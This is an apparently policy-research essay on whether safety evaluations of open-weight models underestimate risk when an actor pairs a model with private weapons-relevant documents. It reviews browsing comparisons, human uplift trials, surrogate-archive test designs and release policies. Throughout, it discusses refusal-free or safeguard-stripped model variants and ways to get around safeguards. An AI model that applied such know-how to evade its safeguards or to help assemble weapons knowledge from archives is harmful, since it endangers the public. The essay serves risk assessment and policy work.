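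The search doesn't have to be very good for the documents to help more than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning adds 6 correct answers here, so the untuned model needs to answer more than 6 of the 25 private questions to score higher. If it reads passages as well as before, the search only has to find the right passage about 27% of the time.

The result can reverse when questions require several passages. If every private question required six, and the model had an independent 80% chance of finding each passage, it would find all six only about 26% of the time. It would then answer about 6.5 of the 25 questions on average, and its total would fall to just under 48. Private documents are therefore a bigger problem for the estimate when a single page is enough to answer a question.

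In the example, a developer that has never seen the private documents can't write the 25 questions that depend on them, so its test would have only the other 75. On that test, the fine-tuned model gets 48 right, and the untuned model gets 42 whether or not it has the private collection. The developer would conclude that fine-tuning produced the more dangerous system, and stronger fine-tuning would make the developer more confident of this. Giving the model a private collection would reveal the problem only if the test also included questions about what the collection contains.

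The totals don't measure danger directly. One of the 15 hands-on questions might cover the step that stops a project, in which case neither 48 nor 60 answers would be enough to complete it. The 18 extra answers also aren't all uplift from the model, since the holder of the documents could have found some of them by reading.

### When the estimate still holds

OpenAI's estimate may still be a good guide to what most people could do with gpt-oss. Few outsiders could match its training methods, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive even to remove a model's safeguards, though it says highly motivated users remain a concern. If OpenAI's advantage in training is large enough, its estimate could exceed what a less skilled actor achieves even with private documents.

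That reply succeeds when the advantage from training is larger than the contribution of the documents. In the invented example it fails, because the training advantage is 6 questions and the documents contribute 18, but it would succeed if the test had eight private questions instead of 25. For gpt-oss, the advantage may not be very large, because most of the improvement in biology came from the browsing tool and the removal of refusals, which others can largely get without OpenAI's training methods.

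The reply also assumes that training is the hard part. That is true of malicious fine-tuning, but an actor who uses retrieval relies on training the developer has already done and mainly needs the documents. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on data-center processors, but the finished model fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b can run on a system with 16 gigabytes.

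Few people have weapons-relevant documents, so this is a demanding requirement, but those who do aren't necessarily good at training models. Tse and colleagues divide actors into four tiers and mention proprietary data only in the top one, alongside expertise and computing power comparable to a developer's own team. An armed group with a captured archive and one good computer would have top-tier data despite belonging near the bottom for its skills. A developer that focuses mainly on who could afford to fine-tune its model would probably overlook such a group.

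#### Web search as a substitute

A developer can learn something about private documents by testing a model with web search. The test measures whether the model can write useful queries, recognize a relevant page, and combine what it finds with what it already knows. If the private collection mostly repeats what is on the web, as the files on the Syrian laptop apparently did, the test also covers most of its contents.

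Web search is a poor substitute when the collection contains facts that exist nowhere else, because a model may search the web flawlessly and still score zero on questions about those facts. A model's success rate on the web can also overstate how well it could search the archive. The web often explains the same thing in several places and in different words, so a model that misses one page can find another. An archive may contain only one copy, as a bad scan full of code names, and gpt-oss can't read images.

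#### Documents that add little

The estimate also holds if private documents make little difference to what an actor can do. This is most likely when the obstacle is equipment or practical skill, or when the documents are so scattered and incomplete that the model can't assemble an answer from them.

OpenAI's results on TroubleshootingBench give this reply some support, because no model it tested reached the experts' score of 36.4%, even though each apparently had the unpublished protocol to read. But those questions depend on hands-on steps, so they resemble the 15 questions at the bottom of the invented example more than the 25 in the middle. The results don't show how much a document adds when the missing knowledge is a fact, a measurement or a design choice that somebody wrote down.

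A developer can't tell from its own data whether documents it doesn't have would add much, because that depends on what they contain. It could reasonably argue that they would add little for a particular kind of weapon if it had evidence that a lack of knowledge isn't what holds people back. It would be harder to argue this for every collection that might exist.

#### Rival models with the same documents

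The last reply concerns marginal risk. Suppose that an actor with a private collection p can already use another open-weight model. The new release then adds

S(new model, w + p) − S(best existing model, w + p)

If both models use the documents equally well, the documents' contribution cancels out in the comparison, so it doesn't matter that the developer hasn't seen them. In the invented example, if a rival model also answered 42 public and 18 private questions, the new release would add nothing. Meta found that a search tool let its small Code World Model perform about as well as a much larger model, which makes it more plausible that both models would use the documents equally well.

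But models with equal knowledge can differ in their skill with documents. Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a copy of Meta's model card for that model, compares it with two open-weight models of similar size, Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B. On WMDP-Bio, which the models answer from memory, all three score between 84.8% and 86.5%. On AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, Muse Glimmer scores 80.0, against 73.3 for Qwen3.6-27B and 68.3 for Gemma4-31B. An actor with thousands of pages to search might therefore find a considerable difference between models that know about the same amount of biology. The size of that difference is unknown because none of these tests used hazardous documents.

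The gpt-oss study can't settle the question either. In its main biology tests, OpenAI gave a browser to gpt-oss but not to DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, so those tests don't compare how well the four models search.

Even when rival models are equally good with documents, the reply shows only that one more release makes little difference, not that the actor's total capability is low. Risk can still build up over a series of releases, so Wallace and colleagues want developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. A developer that tests without the private documents could miss that build-up, because it would underestimate the full capability of every model in the series. If the same archive could take several existing models past High, each new model of similar ability would still pass a marginal comparison.

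## How has uplift from retrieval been measured?

Researchers have studied the benefit of retrieval with two kinds of experiment that measure different things. One kind tests a model on the same questions with and without a search tool. The other, called an uplift trial, compares people who have a model with people who have only the internet.

With w again standing for the public web, the search comparison measures

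S(f, w) − S(f, no documents)

and nobody has to do anything with the answers. An uplift trial measures

P(success | internet, model) − P(success | internet)

If the model in the trial can search, the result combines the benefit of searching with everything else the model does.

### The same model with and without browsing

Deep research, which OpenAI launched in February 2025, runs on an early version of o3 further trained to search the web. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the product's safety report, covers both the launched model and a research version without the final safety training. OpenAI ran several tests with and without browsing. The product can also read files that users upload, but these comparisons concern the public web. The table gives the main results, mostly for the launched version.

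| Test | Are the questions public? | Without browsing | With browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | No | 68% | 72% |
| WMDP, biology questions | Yes | 87% | 90% |
| ProtocolQA, short answers | Yes, in an earlier form | 27% | 28% |
| Hacking challenges, high school level | Yes | 82% | 92% |
| Hacking challenges, university level | Yes | 55% | 91% |
| Hacking challenges, professional level | Yes | 47% | 70% |

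The gains in biology are small. ProtocolQA has 108 questions, so one percentage point is about one question. On another published test of laboratory protocols, scores with and without browsing differed by two points. On 350 unpublished virology questions, the launched version scored 55% with browsing. OpenAI writes that browsing helped on these questions because the model found useful information online, not the answers themselves.

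The model had probably read much of the public web in training, and it scored about 87% on WMDP without browsing, so search could add little. Most answers to the tacit knowledge test presumably aren't online. A private collection may contain documents the model didn't see in training and answers that aren't online, so a four-point gain from searching the web is weak evidence of how much such a collection would help.

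#### When the model finds the answer online

The gains on the hacking challenges are much larger, but mainly because the model looked up solutions. OpenAI used more than 100 public challenges and counted one as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. People had posted solutions to some of these challenges, and in many attempts the model found crucial steps or the hidden string itself.

OpenAI calls this contamination, because the score no longer reflects whether the model can solve the problem. It removed the contaminated attempts and recalculated the success rate for a single attempt. The rate with browsing fell from 62.9% to 59.1% at high school level, from 56.8% to 39% at university level and from 29.6% to 17.7% at professional level. After that correction, the difference between browsing and not browsing was within the margin of error.

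The removed attempts are the relevant ones for estimating the effect of retrieval, though, because the searchable text contained at least part of the answer. Including them raised the success rate by about 18 percentage points at university level. This is only a rough guide to how much a private archive might help, because challenges with solutions online may differ from the rest, and a published solution to the exact problem is about the most helpful document a model could find.

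Correcting for contamination can also change results a developer has already reported. *ChatGPT Agent*, OpenAI's system card for a later product that combines browsing with other tools, reports a lower ProtocolQA score for o3 with browsing than the 43% OpenAI published earlier. OpenAI attributes the drop to further decontamination. On the unpublished tacit knowledge test, OpenAI again found some benefit from browsing.

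According to the deep research card, OpenAI did not use classified or restricted US government information in its nuclear and radiological tests, which limited its ability to assess some steps in developing a weapon. OpenAI concluded from unclassified information that deep research couldn't meaningfully help, but that conclusion doesn't cover someone who has the restricted documents.

#### Questions that depend on the literature

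SecureBio, which also helped test gpt-oss, gave ChatGPT agent ten questions that require a thorough literature search. It chose questions that o3 usually got wrong and whose answers were in a single publication or spread across a specific set of publications. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs. On 15 hard virology troubleshooting questions, the agent failed just as o3 did.

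One would expect this pattern if search helps with facts that somebody has written down but does little for practical troubleshooting. But the evidence is weak. Four correct answers out of ten gives a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 74%. SecureBio chose questions that o3 was bad at, which favors any other model in the comparison. The agent and o3 also differ in ways other than their ability to search.

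Partway through SecureBio's testing, the agent began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of running long chains of searches and code. Its scores on two other tests then fell below o3's. This unplanned change suggests that the long chains had been helping, though they included reasoning and calculation as well as search.

Web-search comparisons may be even less informative about private documents when the models are newer. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports that, on three of four knowledge benchmarks, the OpenAI model scored higher than any model SecureBio had tested before. As models learn more of the public literature in training, searching the web for it should add less.

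### Meta's Llama 3 trial

A model's score doesn't measure what a person could do with its answers. Meta ran an uplift trial before releasing its open-weight Llama 3 models in 2024. It appears to be the published experiment with human participants that most closely resembles searching a prepared collection.

Meta gave teams six hours to write a fictional plan for a chemical or biological attack. Each team was either two people with no formal training or two people with some training and practical experience in science or operations. The plans had to cover every major stage, from obtaining an agent to using it.

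The control teams had only the internet, while the other teams also had Llama 3, which could search the web, read PDFs, run code and search a collection of several hundred relevant scientific papers. Meta had found the papers by keyword search and loaded them into the system in advance.

Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning then scored each plan at four stages, judging its scientific accuracy, detail, ability to avoid detection and likelihood of success. To reduce bias, Meta used a Delphi process, in which experts typically revise their scores after seeing one another's, and combined the results into an overall score for each plan.

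Meta found no significant uplift, either overall or when it analyzed the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter models separately, or the chemical and biological plans separately. It concluded that releasing Llama 3 had a low risk of increasing the danger of such attacks.

Meta strengthened the trial by running a preliminary study to check the design and calculate how many participants it needed, and by testing people working with a model instead of a model alone. However, its account of the trial doesn't include the number of teams or a confidence interval. "No significant uplift" could therefore mean that the effect was close to zero or that it was moderate and the trial didn't detect it.

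#### Why it doesn't settle the private case

The papers in Meta's collection came from the scientific literature, so the control teams could have found many of them online. The collection saved the other teams some searching but, unlike a private archive, probably gave them little information that the control teams couldn't get.

Scientific papers are also easier to use than most internal documents, and Meta had already picked out the relevant ones. A trial with a few hundred of them doesn't test whether a model can find the right page in something like the Iranian archive.

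Meta also tested retrieval together with web search, code execution and the model's own knowledge, so a positive result would not have shown which of them helped. The null result is slightly more informative, because it suggests that none of them helped much on this task. But a benefit from the papers could have been offset by something else, such as time lost on the model's wrong answers.

Finally, Llama 3 is old, and current open-weight models are much better at the repeated searching and long reading that an archive requires.

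Meta also ran a cybersecurity trial in which 62 volunteers, half of them novices, attempted a simulated attack with only the internet, then a different one of similar difficulty with both the internet and Llama 3 405B. Neither novices nor experts benefited significantly from the model. Testing the same people in both conditions removes differences in ability between groups, but everyone had the model second, so practice or fatigue could have affected the result.

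### Novices in a laboratory

In the largest published trial of novices doing laboratory biology, models made little difference to how many people finished the work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet plus models (77 people). The participants spent eight weeks on five tasks that together modeled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody made anything dangerous.

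Each participant received a goal for each task but no protocol. Both groups could use search engines, scientific databases, online textbooks and YouTube, and could read forums but not post. The model group could also use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, with the safety classifiers off. Hong and colleagues do not describe a prepared document collection for either group.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people in the model group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

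So few people finished that the trial had little statistical power. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial, and estimated that access to AI models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The interval includes a small reduction in the chance of success as well as a substantial increase. The group with access also got further within tasks, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. A modest benefit therefore looks more likely than none, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence against a very large one.

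Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. If people need to see a technique, an archive of text probably won't help them much, with or without a model. In the DNA assembly task, though, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a document with the right details could correct these factual errors. But people could also read such a document themselves, so it wouldn't necessarily increase the uplift from the model.

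Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. Participants had only four hours of training in using models, and about 40% of those with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis. The models also date from mid-2025. On the other hand, the researchers supplied a working laboratory and the materials, which a real novice would have to obtain.

### Novices at a computer

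Models of the same generation made a much larger difference when novices only had to answer questions or write code. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Ten, most without scientific backgrounds, answered written questions, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 could program, and each worked either with models or without them throughout, usually on a single longer task.

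The control group could search the internet but could not use AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The model group had several models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and could also use Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report, once an hour. As in Meta's trial, the comparison therefore tests a model and search together.

Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate overall, but this figure is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Models raised accuracy itself from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of roughly three and a half. The average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7% on SecureBio's virology test and from 10.4% to 41.3% on its human pathogens test. Novices with models scored above the experts' averages on both tests, though they had up to 90 minutes per question and the experts had at most 30.

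The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On SecureBio's molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices using models averaged 25.3%. If people get less out of a model than it can provide, a trial with novices will understate what a more skilled user could do. A trial with an archive could have the same problem, because a beginner who asks a few questions would learn less than someone who sets the model to search systematically.

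Contamination affected this trial as well. A few participants found questions from two of the public benchmarks posted online in full. Zhang and colleagues ended data collection early for one benchmark and asked participants not to look up answers for the other.

The large difference between this trial's result and the laboratory trial's probably comes mostly from the tasks, since the models overlap. Choosing the right answer about an experiment is much easier than getting the experiment to work. But Meta's trial also used written work and found no significant effect. This trial's better models could explain the difference, as could the fact that Meta's participants wrote open-ended plans instead of answering questions with known answers. In either case, Meta's result is a poor guide to what current models would add to written work.

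#### When everyone had the key paper

One task in the study comes close to testing a person who already has the relevant document. In this virology design exercise, which lasted up to 13 hours, every participant received the main published paper on the method and had two hours at the start to study it. Novices with models did no better than those without, averaging 53.4% compared with 58.2%.

Once people had the right paper, even novices got more than half of the available marks, and using a model did not measurably raise scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that supplying the paper turned the task from a literature search into a reading exercise. This supports the objection that someone with the documents can just read them.

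The result is weak evidence because only about 15 people attempted the task, the researchers accidentally left out a required part of the instructions, and the models sometimes refused to help. A fair test of retrieval would have let the models search the paper, but the researchers didn't provide it, so the models had to find suitable literature themselves. A single published paper, with two hours set aside for reading, is also very different from a captured archive.

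### The missing comparison

None of these trials compares people who have private documents and a model with people who have the same documents but no model. Four situations help show what is missing, and each letter stands for the chance of success, or the average score, in one of them.

| | Without a model | With a model |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | A | B |
| Internet and private documents, with ordinary search | C | D |

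Hong and colleagues compared B with A, as did Zhang and colleagues on most of their tasks. Meta made much the same comparison, because the papers it gave to one group were published. But the uplift for someone with a private collection is D − C.

B − A does not determine D − C. Suppose that novices score 5% with the internet alone and 17% with a model, so that B − A is 12 points. If the private documents are clear and well organized, people might score 50% by reading them and 55% with a model's help, so the uplift, D − C, is only 5 points. If the documents are in a foreign language and written for specialists, people might score 8% by reading them and 50% with a model, an uplift of 42 points. Both cases fit the same trial result, and so does a third in which the model lowers people's scores by misreading the documents or inventing what they leave out.

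The system cards show that browsing improved one model's answers by a few points on some biology tests, but these results don't solve the problem because the documents were public and no people were involved. The open-book test by O'Brien and colleagues supplied the right page, but it didn't measure how well people could use that page without the model. Likewise, the gpt-oss study measured how much browsing helped the model, not how much it helped people.

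The virology exercise with the shared paper is the only one of these human comparisons in which both groups had the key document. It would have come much closer to measuring D − C if that document had been unpublished and the models had been able to search it. The strongest reason to expect a small uplift comes from documents that were easy to read. The argument that uplift could be large rests most strongly on documents that are hard to read, and no trial has tested it.

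## How could the route be tested, and what should release decisions assume meanwhile?

A developer can learn a good deal about how its model would handle a private archive by testing it on a surrogate collection, a set of harmless unpublished documents that stand in for hazardous private ones. The elevator company's manuals would be a suitable first collection because they run to thousands of pages, are full of in-house jargon, and were not in the model's training data.

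### Choosing the harmless documents

Unpublished protocols and manuals are the closest substitute for private weapons-relevant documents because people wrote them for colleagues. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench shows that a developer can commission such documents, though its 52 protocols were short and the model didn't have to search for them. Borrowing an existing archive from a company or laboratory would give the developer a larger and messier collection. The files would have to stay off the internet and out of training data for the test to keep working.

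Papers published after the model's training cost almost nothing, and new ones keep appearing. But scientists write papers for strangers and explain their terms. Papers are also on the web, so the developer would have to block them whenever the model is supposed to have only public sources. Each paper is useful only briefly, because the next model will probably have trained on it.

A developer could also invent a technical field, with its own parts, rules and vocabulary, and write the archive itself. No model can have learned such a field, and the developer can decide how many pages each answer requires, which pages use code names, and which contradict each other. But an invented field probably understates how well fine-tuning works. Marosi and Antal's chess models learned a real rule from much less data than an artificial one, helped by their earlier training on chess. Published science would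 similarly help someone training a model on a real archive. Real documents are therefore better for comparing retrieval with fine-tuning, while invented ones are better for finding where a search fails.

### A possible design

Each cell in the table below stands for a score on the same set of questions. The fine-tuned model has been trained on public material about the collection's subject, as OpenAI's model was for biology.

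| | No documents | Public web | Public web and surrogate collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | R<sub>0</sub> | R<sub>1</sub> | R<sub>2</sub> |
| Refusal-free model | U<sub>0</sub> | U<sub>1</sub> | U<sub>2</sub> |
| Fine-tuned model | F<sub>0</sub> | F<sub>1</sub> | F<sub>2</sub> |
| People without a model | not tested | H<sub>1</sub> | H<sub>2</sub> |
| People with the best of the three models | not tested | G<sub>1</sub> | G<sub>2</sub> |

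A developer that estimates the worst case through fine-tuning and web search is measuring F<sub>1</sub>. The amount by which missing documents make that kind of estimate too low is

max(R<sub>2</sub>, U<sub>2</sub>, F<sub>2</sub>) − max(R<sub>1</sub>, U<sub>1</sub>, F<sub>1</sub>)

Smaller comparisons help to explain the result:

- U<sub>2</sub> − U<sub>1</sub> is what the collection adds for someone who does no training on the subject, and F<sub>1</sub> − U<sub>1</sub> is what that training adds for someone who has no collection.
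- (F<sub>2</sub> − F<sub>1</sub>) − (U<sub>2</sub> − U<sub>1</sub>) is negative if fine-tuning made the model worse at using documents, as it did in the experiments by Ovadia and colleagues.
- U<sub>1</sub> − U<sub>0</sub> should be close to zero on questions that only the collection can answer. If it isn't, the answers have leaked onto the web.
- G<sub>2</sub> − H<sub>2</sub> is the uplift for people who already hold the documents, which the published human trials leave out.

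R<sub>2</sub> and U<sub>2</sub> should be nearly equal, because a model has little reason to refuse questions about elevators. A large difference would suggest that removing the refusals had damaged the model.

The developer could also train a version of the model on the surrogate collection and test it without access to those documents. If that version scores below U<sub>2</sub>, searching the documents helped more than training on them.

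Some questions should depend on pages the developer has deliberately left out. Israel took only about a fifth of the Iranian archive, so anyone holding a stolen collection will often ask about something that isn't in it. The developer would count how often the model invents an answer to these questions.

The test needs hundreds of questions. Let b be the share of questions that a model gets right only with the collection, and c the share that it gets right only without it. For n independent questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference, b − c, is about

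1.96 × √[(b + c − (b − c)<sup>2</sup>) / n]

If b is 15% and c is 5%, the collection adds 10 points. With 52 questions, the margin is about 12 points, so the developer couldn't distinguish that gain from zero. With 400 questions, the margin is about 4 points. In practice it would be somewhat larger, because a search that misses a page fails every question about that page.

### Why surrogate scores may not transfer

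Most differences between a harmless collection and a hazardous one make the surrogate score too high. The model learned ordinary engineering in pretraining, but its developer may have filtered the science behind the weapon out of the training data. Safeguards such as circuit breaking act on hazardous topics and would not interfere with questions about an elevator manual. A borrowed archive is also likely to have fewer bad scans and missing volumes than a stolen one.

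A developer could partly correct for filtering by also removing a harmless subject from the training data, much as Rathi and Radford did with a medical topic, and building the surrogate collection around that subject. But this requires pretraining a model for the purpose, which few developers would pay for at full size.

But a test could also understate the risk, because a patient actor could spend months adapting search software to a single archive, while an evaluator may have a few weeks to cover a dozen risks. Even a high score wouldn't show whether anyone could act on the answers, since a person could explain fault 41 correctly and still be unable to fix the elevator.

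For these reasons, a surrogate score isn't an estimate of what a model could do with a weapons archive. Running the test on several very different collections would show how far to trust the score. If the documents add between 5 and 40 points depending on the collection, any single figure for an unseen archive is a guess, and a cautious developer would use the high end. If every collection adds about 20 points, the developer has some reason to expect a similar gain from an unseen archive.

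Only someone who has real hazardous documents can check this directly. They could run the same design on a restricted collection and a harmless one, and publish just the two gains.

### Testing with restricted documents

Governments are the obvious candidates to run such a test, and the United States already has most of what it would need. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the federal standards agency. NIST (2026) describes agreements with AI companies that support testing in classified environments, and reports that developers frequently provide CAISI with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed. According to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*, the center has completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

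CAISI can also draw on the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in national security risks from AI. NIST lists the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security among its initial members, along with the Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories. The Department of Energy names Lawrence Livermore and Sandia among them, and both work on US nuclear weapons. *AI and the Future of Medical Countermeasures to Protect Against Biological Threats* argues that such laboratories can host AI training on classified or sensitive data, so they could presumably host a search index too.

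None of this shows that anyone has let a model search restricted documents. "Testing in classified environments" could mean that, but it could also mean asking a model secret questions without giving it any documents, or using secure computers. *US to evaluate upcoming models*, a news summary, reports that the administration did not disclose the details of its agreements with the companies.

Once a model's weights are public, a national laboratory can download them and test the model alongside its own archive without asking the developer. By then, the result can no longer stop the release, though it could still inform decisions about later models. Before release, the model may be available only through the developer's servers, where no government would send classified files. Evaluators would need an early copy of the weights to run the test before release.

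#### What outsiders can check

The joint evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shows how much governments can publish. The model became available on July 16, 2026, and Moonshot planned to release the weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23. The two institutes ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of developing software exploits, compared with 24% for Z.AI's earlier GLM-5.2. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5.

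ExploitBench is public and has 41 tasks, so anyone with the weights could repeat that part. The assessment also includes error bars and explains how the simulated network differs from a real one, but it doesn't cover biology, chemistry or supplied documents. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also covers only cybersecurity. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 included biology and found that the model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive questions than those of American models. That result only measures refusals, and CAISI notes that people who host the model themselves can get around them.

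Outsiders could check much less if the archive were classified, because they couldn't see the documents or judge whether the questions were fair. An agency could still publish the size of the collection, the number of questions, the models compared, the gain from the documents, and the same models' scores on a public surrogate collection. Outsiders could rerun the surrogate part, and if their results differed greatly from the published scores, they would have a reason to distrust the classified part. A second government with its own archive could repeat the whole test.

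### What to assume until then

A developer that leaves private documents out of its analysis in effect assumes that they add nothing. A more defensible default is to assume that an actor has a copy of the model that doesn't refuse requests, competent search software and readable files. The developer could use its highest surrogate result to estimate how much the documents add.

The framework by Tse and colleagues at Concordia AI and Z.AI could accommodate such an assumption. They judge a release by its deployment environment, the actors who could misuse it, the capabilities it gives them, and society's resilience. A release crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. Because an open-weight developer can't choose its users or watch what they do, they set the threshold at a lower level of capability than for a closed-weight model, but leave the size of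 the reduction to the developer's judgment.

They sort actors into four tiers: ordinary users, who don't modify weights; skilled developers; professional teams; and well-resourced actors, the only tier with proprietary data. They stress that the tiers interact. For example, a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it for ordinary users to download. They don't consider documents moving between tiers, such as from a state program to a smuggler or a thief, but the same argument applies.

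Tse and colleagues focus on tampering with the model when they describe how to test for the worst case. In their section on mitigation, they concede that filtering a model's training data "does not prevent it from using dangerous information that is fed in", and that prompts can reintroduce knowledge a developer has removed, but they don't propose a test for this. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, also focuses on tampering, recommending that open-weight models be tested for worst-case misuse "including deliberate retraining for harm".

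In the framework's green zone, developers may publish a model's weights if the risk stays broadly acceptable even for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned variants. A model could pass that test and still be too dangerous when used with an archive of private weapons-relevant documents. Adding a variant with access to such documents to the test would fix the omission.

#### Retesting

Tse and colleagues want developers to retest whenever they materially change the training data, post-training methods, architecture, tool use, agent capabilities or form of release. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 shows how wrong a developer could be to assume that old safety results still apply. According to its model card, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all of its improvement came from post-training, including a rise in its ExploitBench score from 24.4 to 54.4.

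Tool use in biology deserves the same caution. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) evaluated seven AI agents and found they could select specialized software and take the first steps in using it. A model that becomes better at searching could likewise get more from an archive without learning any new science.

But the rule covers only the developer's own changes. Once the weights are public, anyone can connect them to better search software. A developer should therefore test the model with the best search tools it can build, even if it doesn't plan to release those tools.

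### A safety margin

The simplest response is to leave room in the threshold for documents the developer hasn't seen. If E is the estimate, T the threshold and m the margin, the developer publishes the weights only if

E + m < T

In the invented example with 100 questions, the developer's estimate was 48 and private documents added 18. The estimate is below a threshold of 60, so the model passes if there is no margin, but adding a margin of 18 brings the total to 66 and the model fails. The margin would also hold back every other model that scores between 42 and 60, including models that would be dangerous only to the extent that somebody has an archive of private documents.

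That is a substantial drawback, because searching private files on one's own machines is one of the main legitimate reasons to want open weights. Tse and colleagues add that some interpretability and alignment research requires direct access to the parameters. Open weights also help defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after guardrails had stopped American models from helping.

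A margin also does nothing about models that are already public, such as Kimi K3, which someone with an archive can use today. If one developer holds back a better model, another may soon publish one that is just as capable. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tests as closed-weight models from four to seven months earlier. Unless most developers adopt a similar margin, it mainly delays access to better models.

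### Staged release

Tse and colleagues recommend staged release for their yellow zone, where the risk is tolerable only with further precautions. A developer might first give access to vetted researchers, then offer the model through its own servers, and publish the weights last. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes tiers, with openness depending on demonstrated safety. Staged release is attractive because every stage before the last is reversible. As Casper and colleagues point out, OpenAI could withdraw a faulty update to its closed-weight GPT-4o in April 2025, but couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

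GLM-5.3 is the framework's example. On August 14, 2026, Z.AI announced that it would delay releasing the weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Selected security partners tested it in controlled settings during the delay. Z.AI released the weights on August 28. Axios reports that the company acknowledged it would have no control over how people modified or used the weights after release.

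Z.AI helped write the framework, so the example isn't independent support for it. The example is also about cybersecurity, and the benchmarks in the model card include no biological or chemical tests and none with private documents. Two weeks may be enough to try a model on known software flaws, but it is little time to build a restricted collection, write questions about it and run people through the comparison. A laboratory would need to have all of that ready in advance.

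The license doesn't help with private archives either. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites a Z.AI executive as saying that organizations need a security review only if they have more than $10 billion in annual revenue and offer the model to others as a service. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* instead describes the license as MIT, which is permissive. On either account, someone searching stolen files on their own computer wouldn't need a review.

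Size is more of an obstacle. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which at one byte each would take up about 753 gigabytes, far more than a single graphics card can hold. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. This is much less reassuring for a model like Muse Glimmer, which was small enough to run offline on one card.

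Monitoring the early stages of a staged release is unlikely to reveal anything about private collections. A person who wants to keep an archive secret has no reason to send it to the developer's servers and can wait for the weights. Staged release helps with this problem only if evaluators use the delay to run their own tests of the model with documents. The drawbacks are modest if the delay is short, but vetting can favor established institutions over small groups and researchers in other countries.

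### Controlling the documents

Governments could instead make hazardous documents harder to obtain. The most developed recent proposal, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), would sort newly created pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. The lowest, BDL-0, covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Controls tighten at higher levels, where the data are more likely to help an AI system acquire dangerous capabilities.

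For especially sensitive data, they propose trusted research environments. Approved scientists send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only outputs that pass a check can leave. Health researchers in England and the United States already work this way with patient records. Other proposed tools include logs of who opened which file, limits on bulk downloads, and decoy records that reveal an intruder.

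Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controlling the data needed for harmful fine-tuning would lessen concerns about releasing models openly. If they are right, restricting a small amount of data could spare developers much broader restrictions on models. The same should hold for retrieval, since a model can't search a document that its user never obtained.

However, the levels rank data by what a model could learn from training on it. Retrieval would probably need a different ranking, because a large dataset that is valuable for training may be almost useless to read. One page of clear explanation may be exactly what someone searching an archive needs, even if it is too little to train on. The proposal also leaves out nuclear and chemical documents, which made up much of the Iraqi and Iranian collections. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) also proposes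 tiers, but for access to specialized software.

Researchers disagree more about how much data to put in the tiers than about whether to have them. Yassif, a biosecurity specialist at NTI, calls it an open question whether controls should cover only data linked to human pathogens or a broader range. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the data-level proposal, told Axios for *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that legitimate researchers should have access but nobody should post such data where downloads can't be traced.

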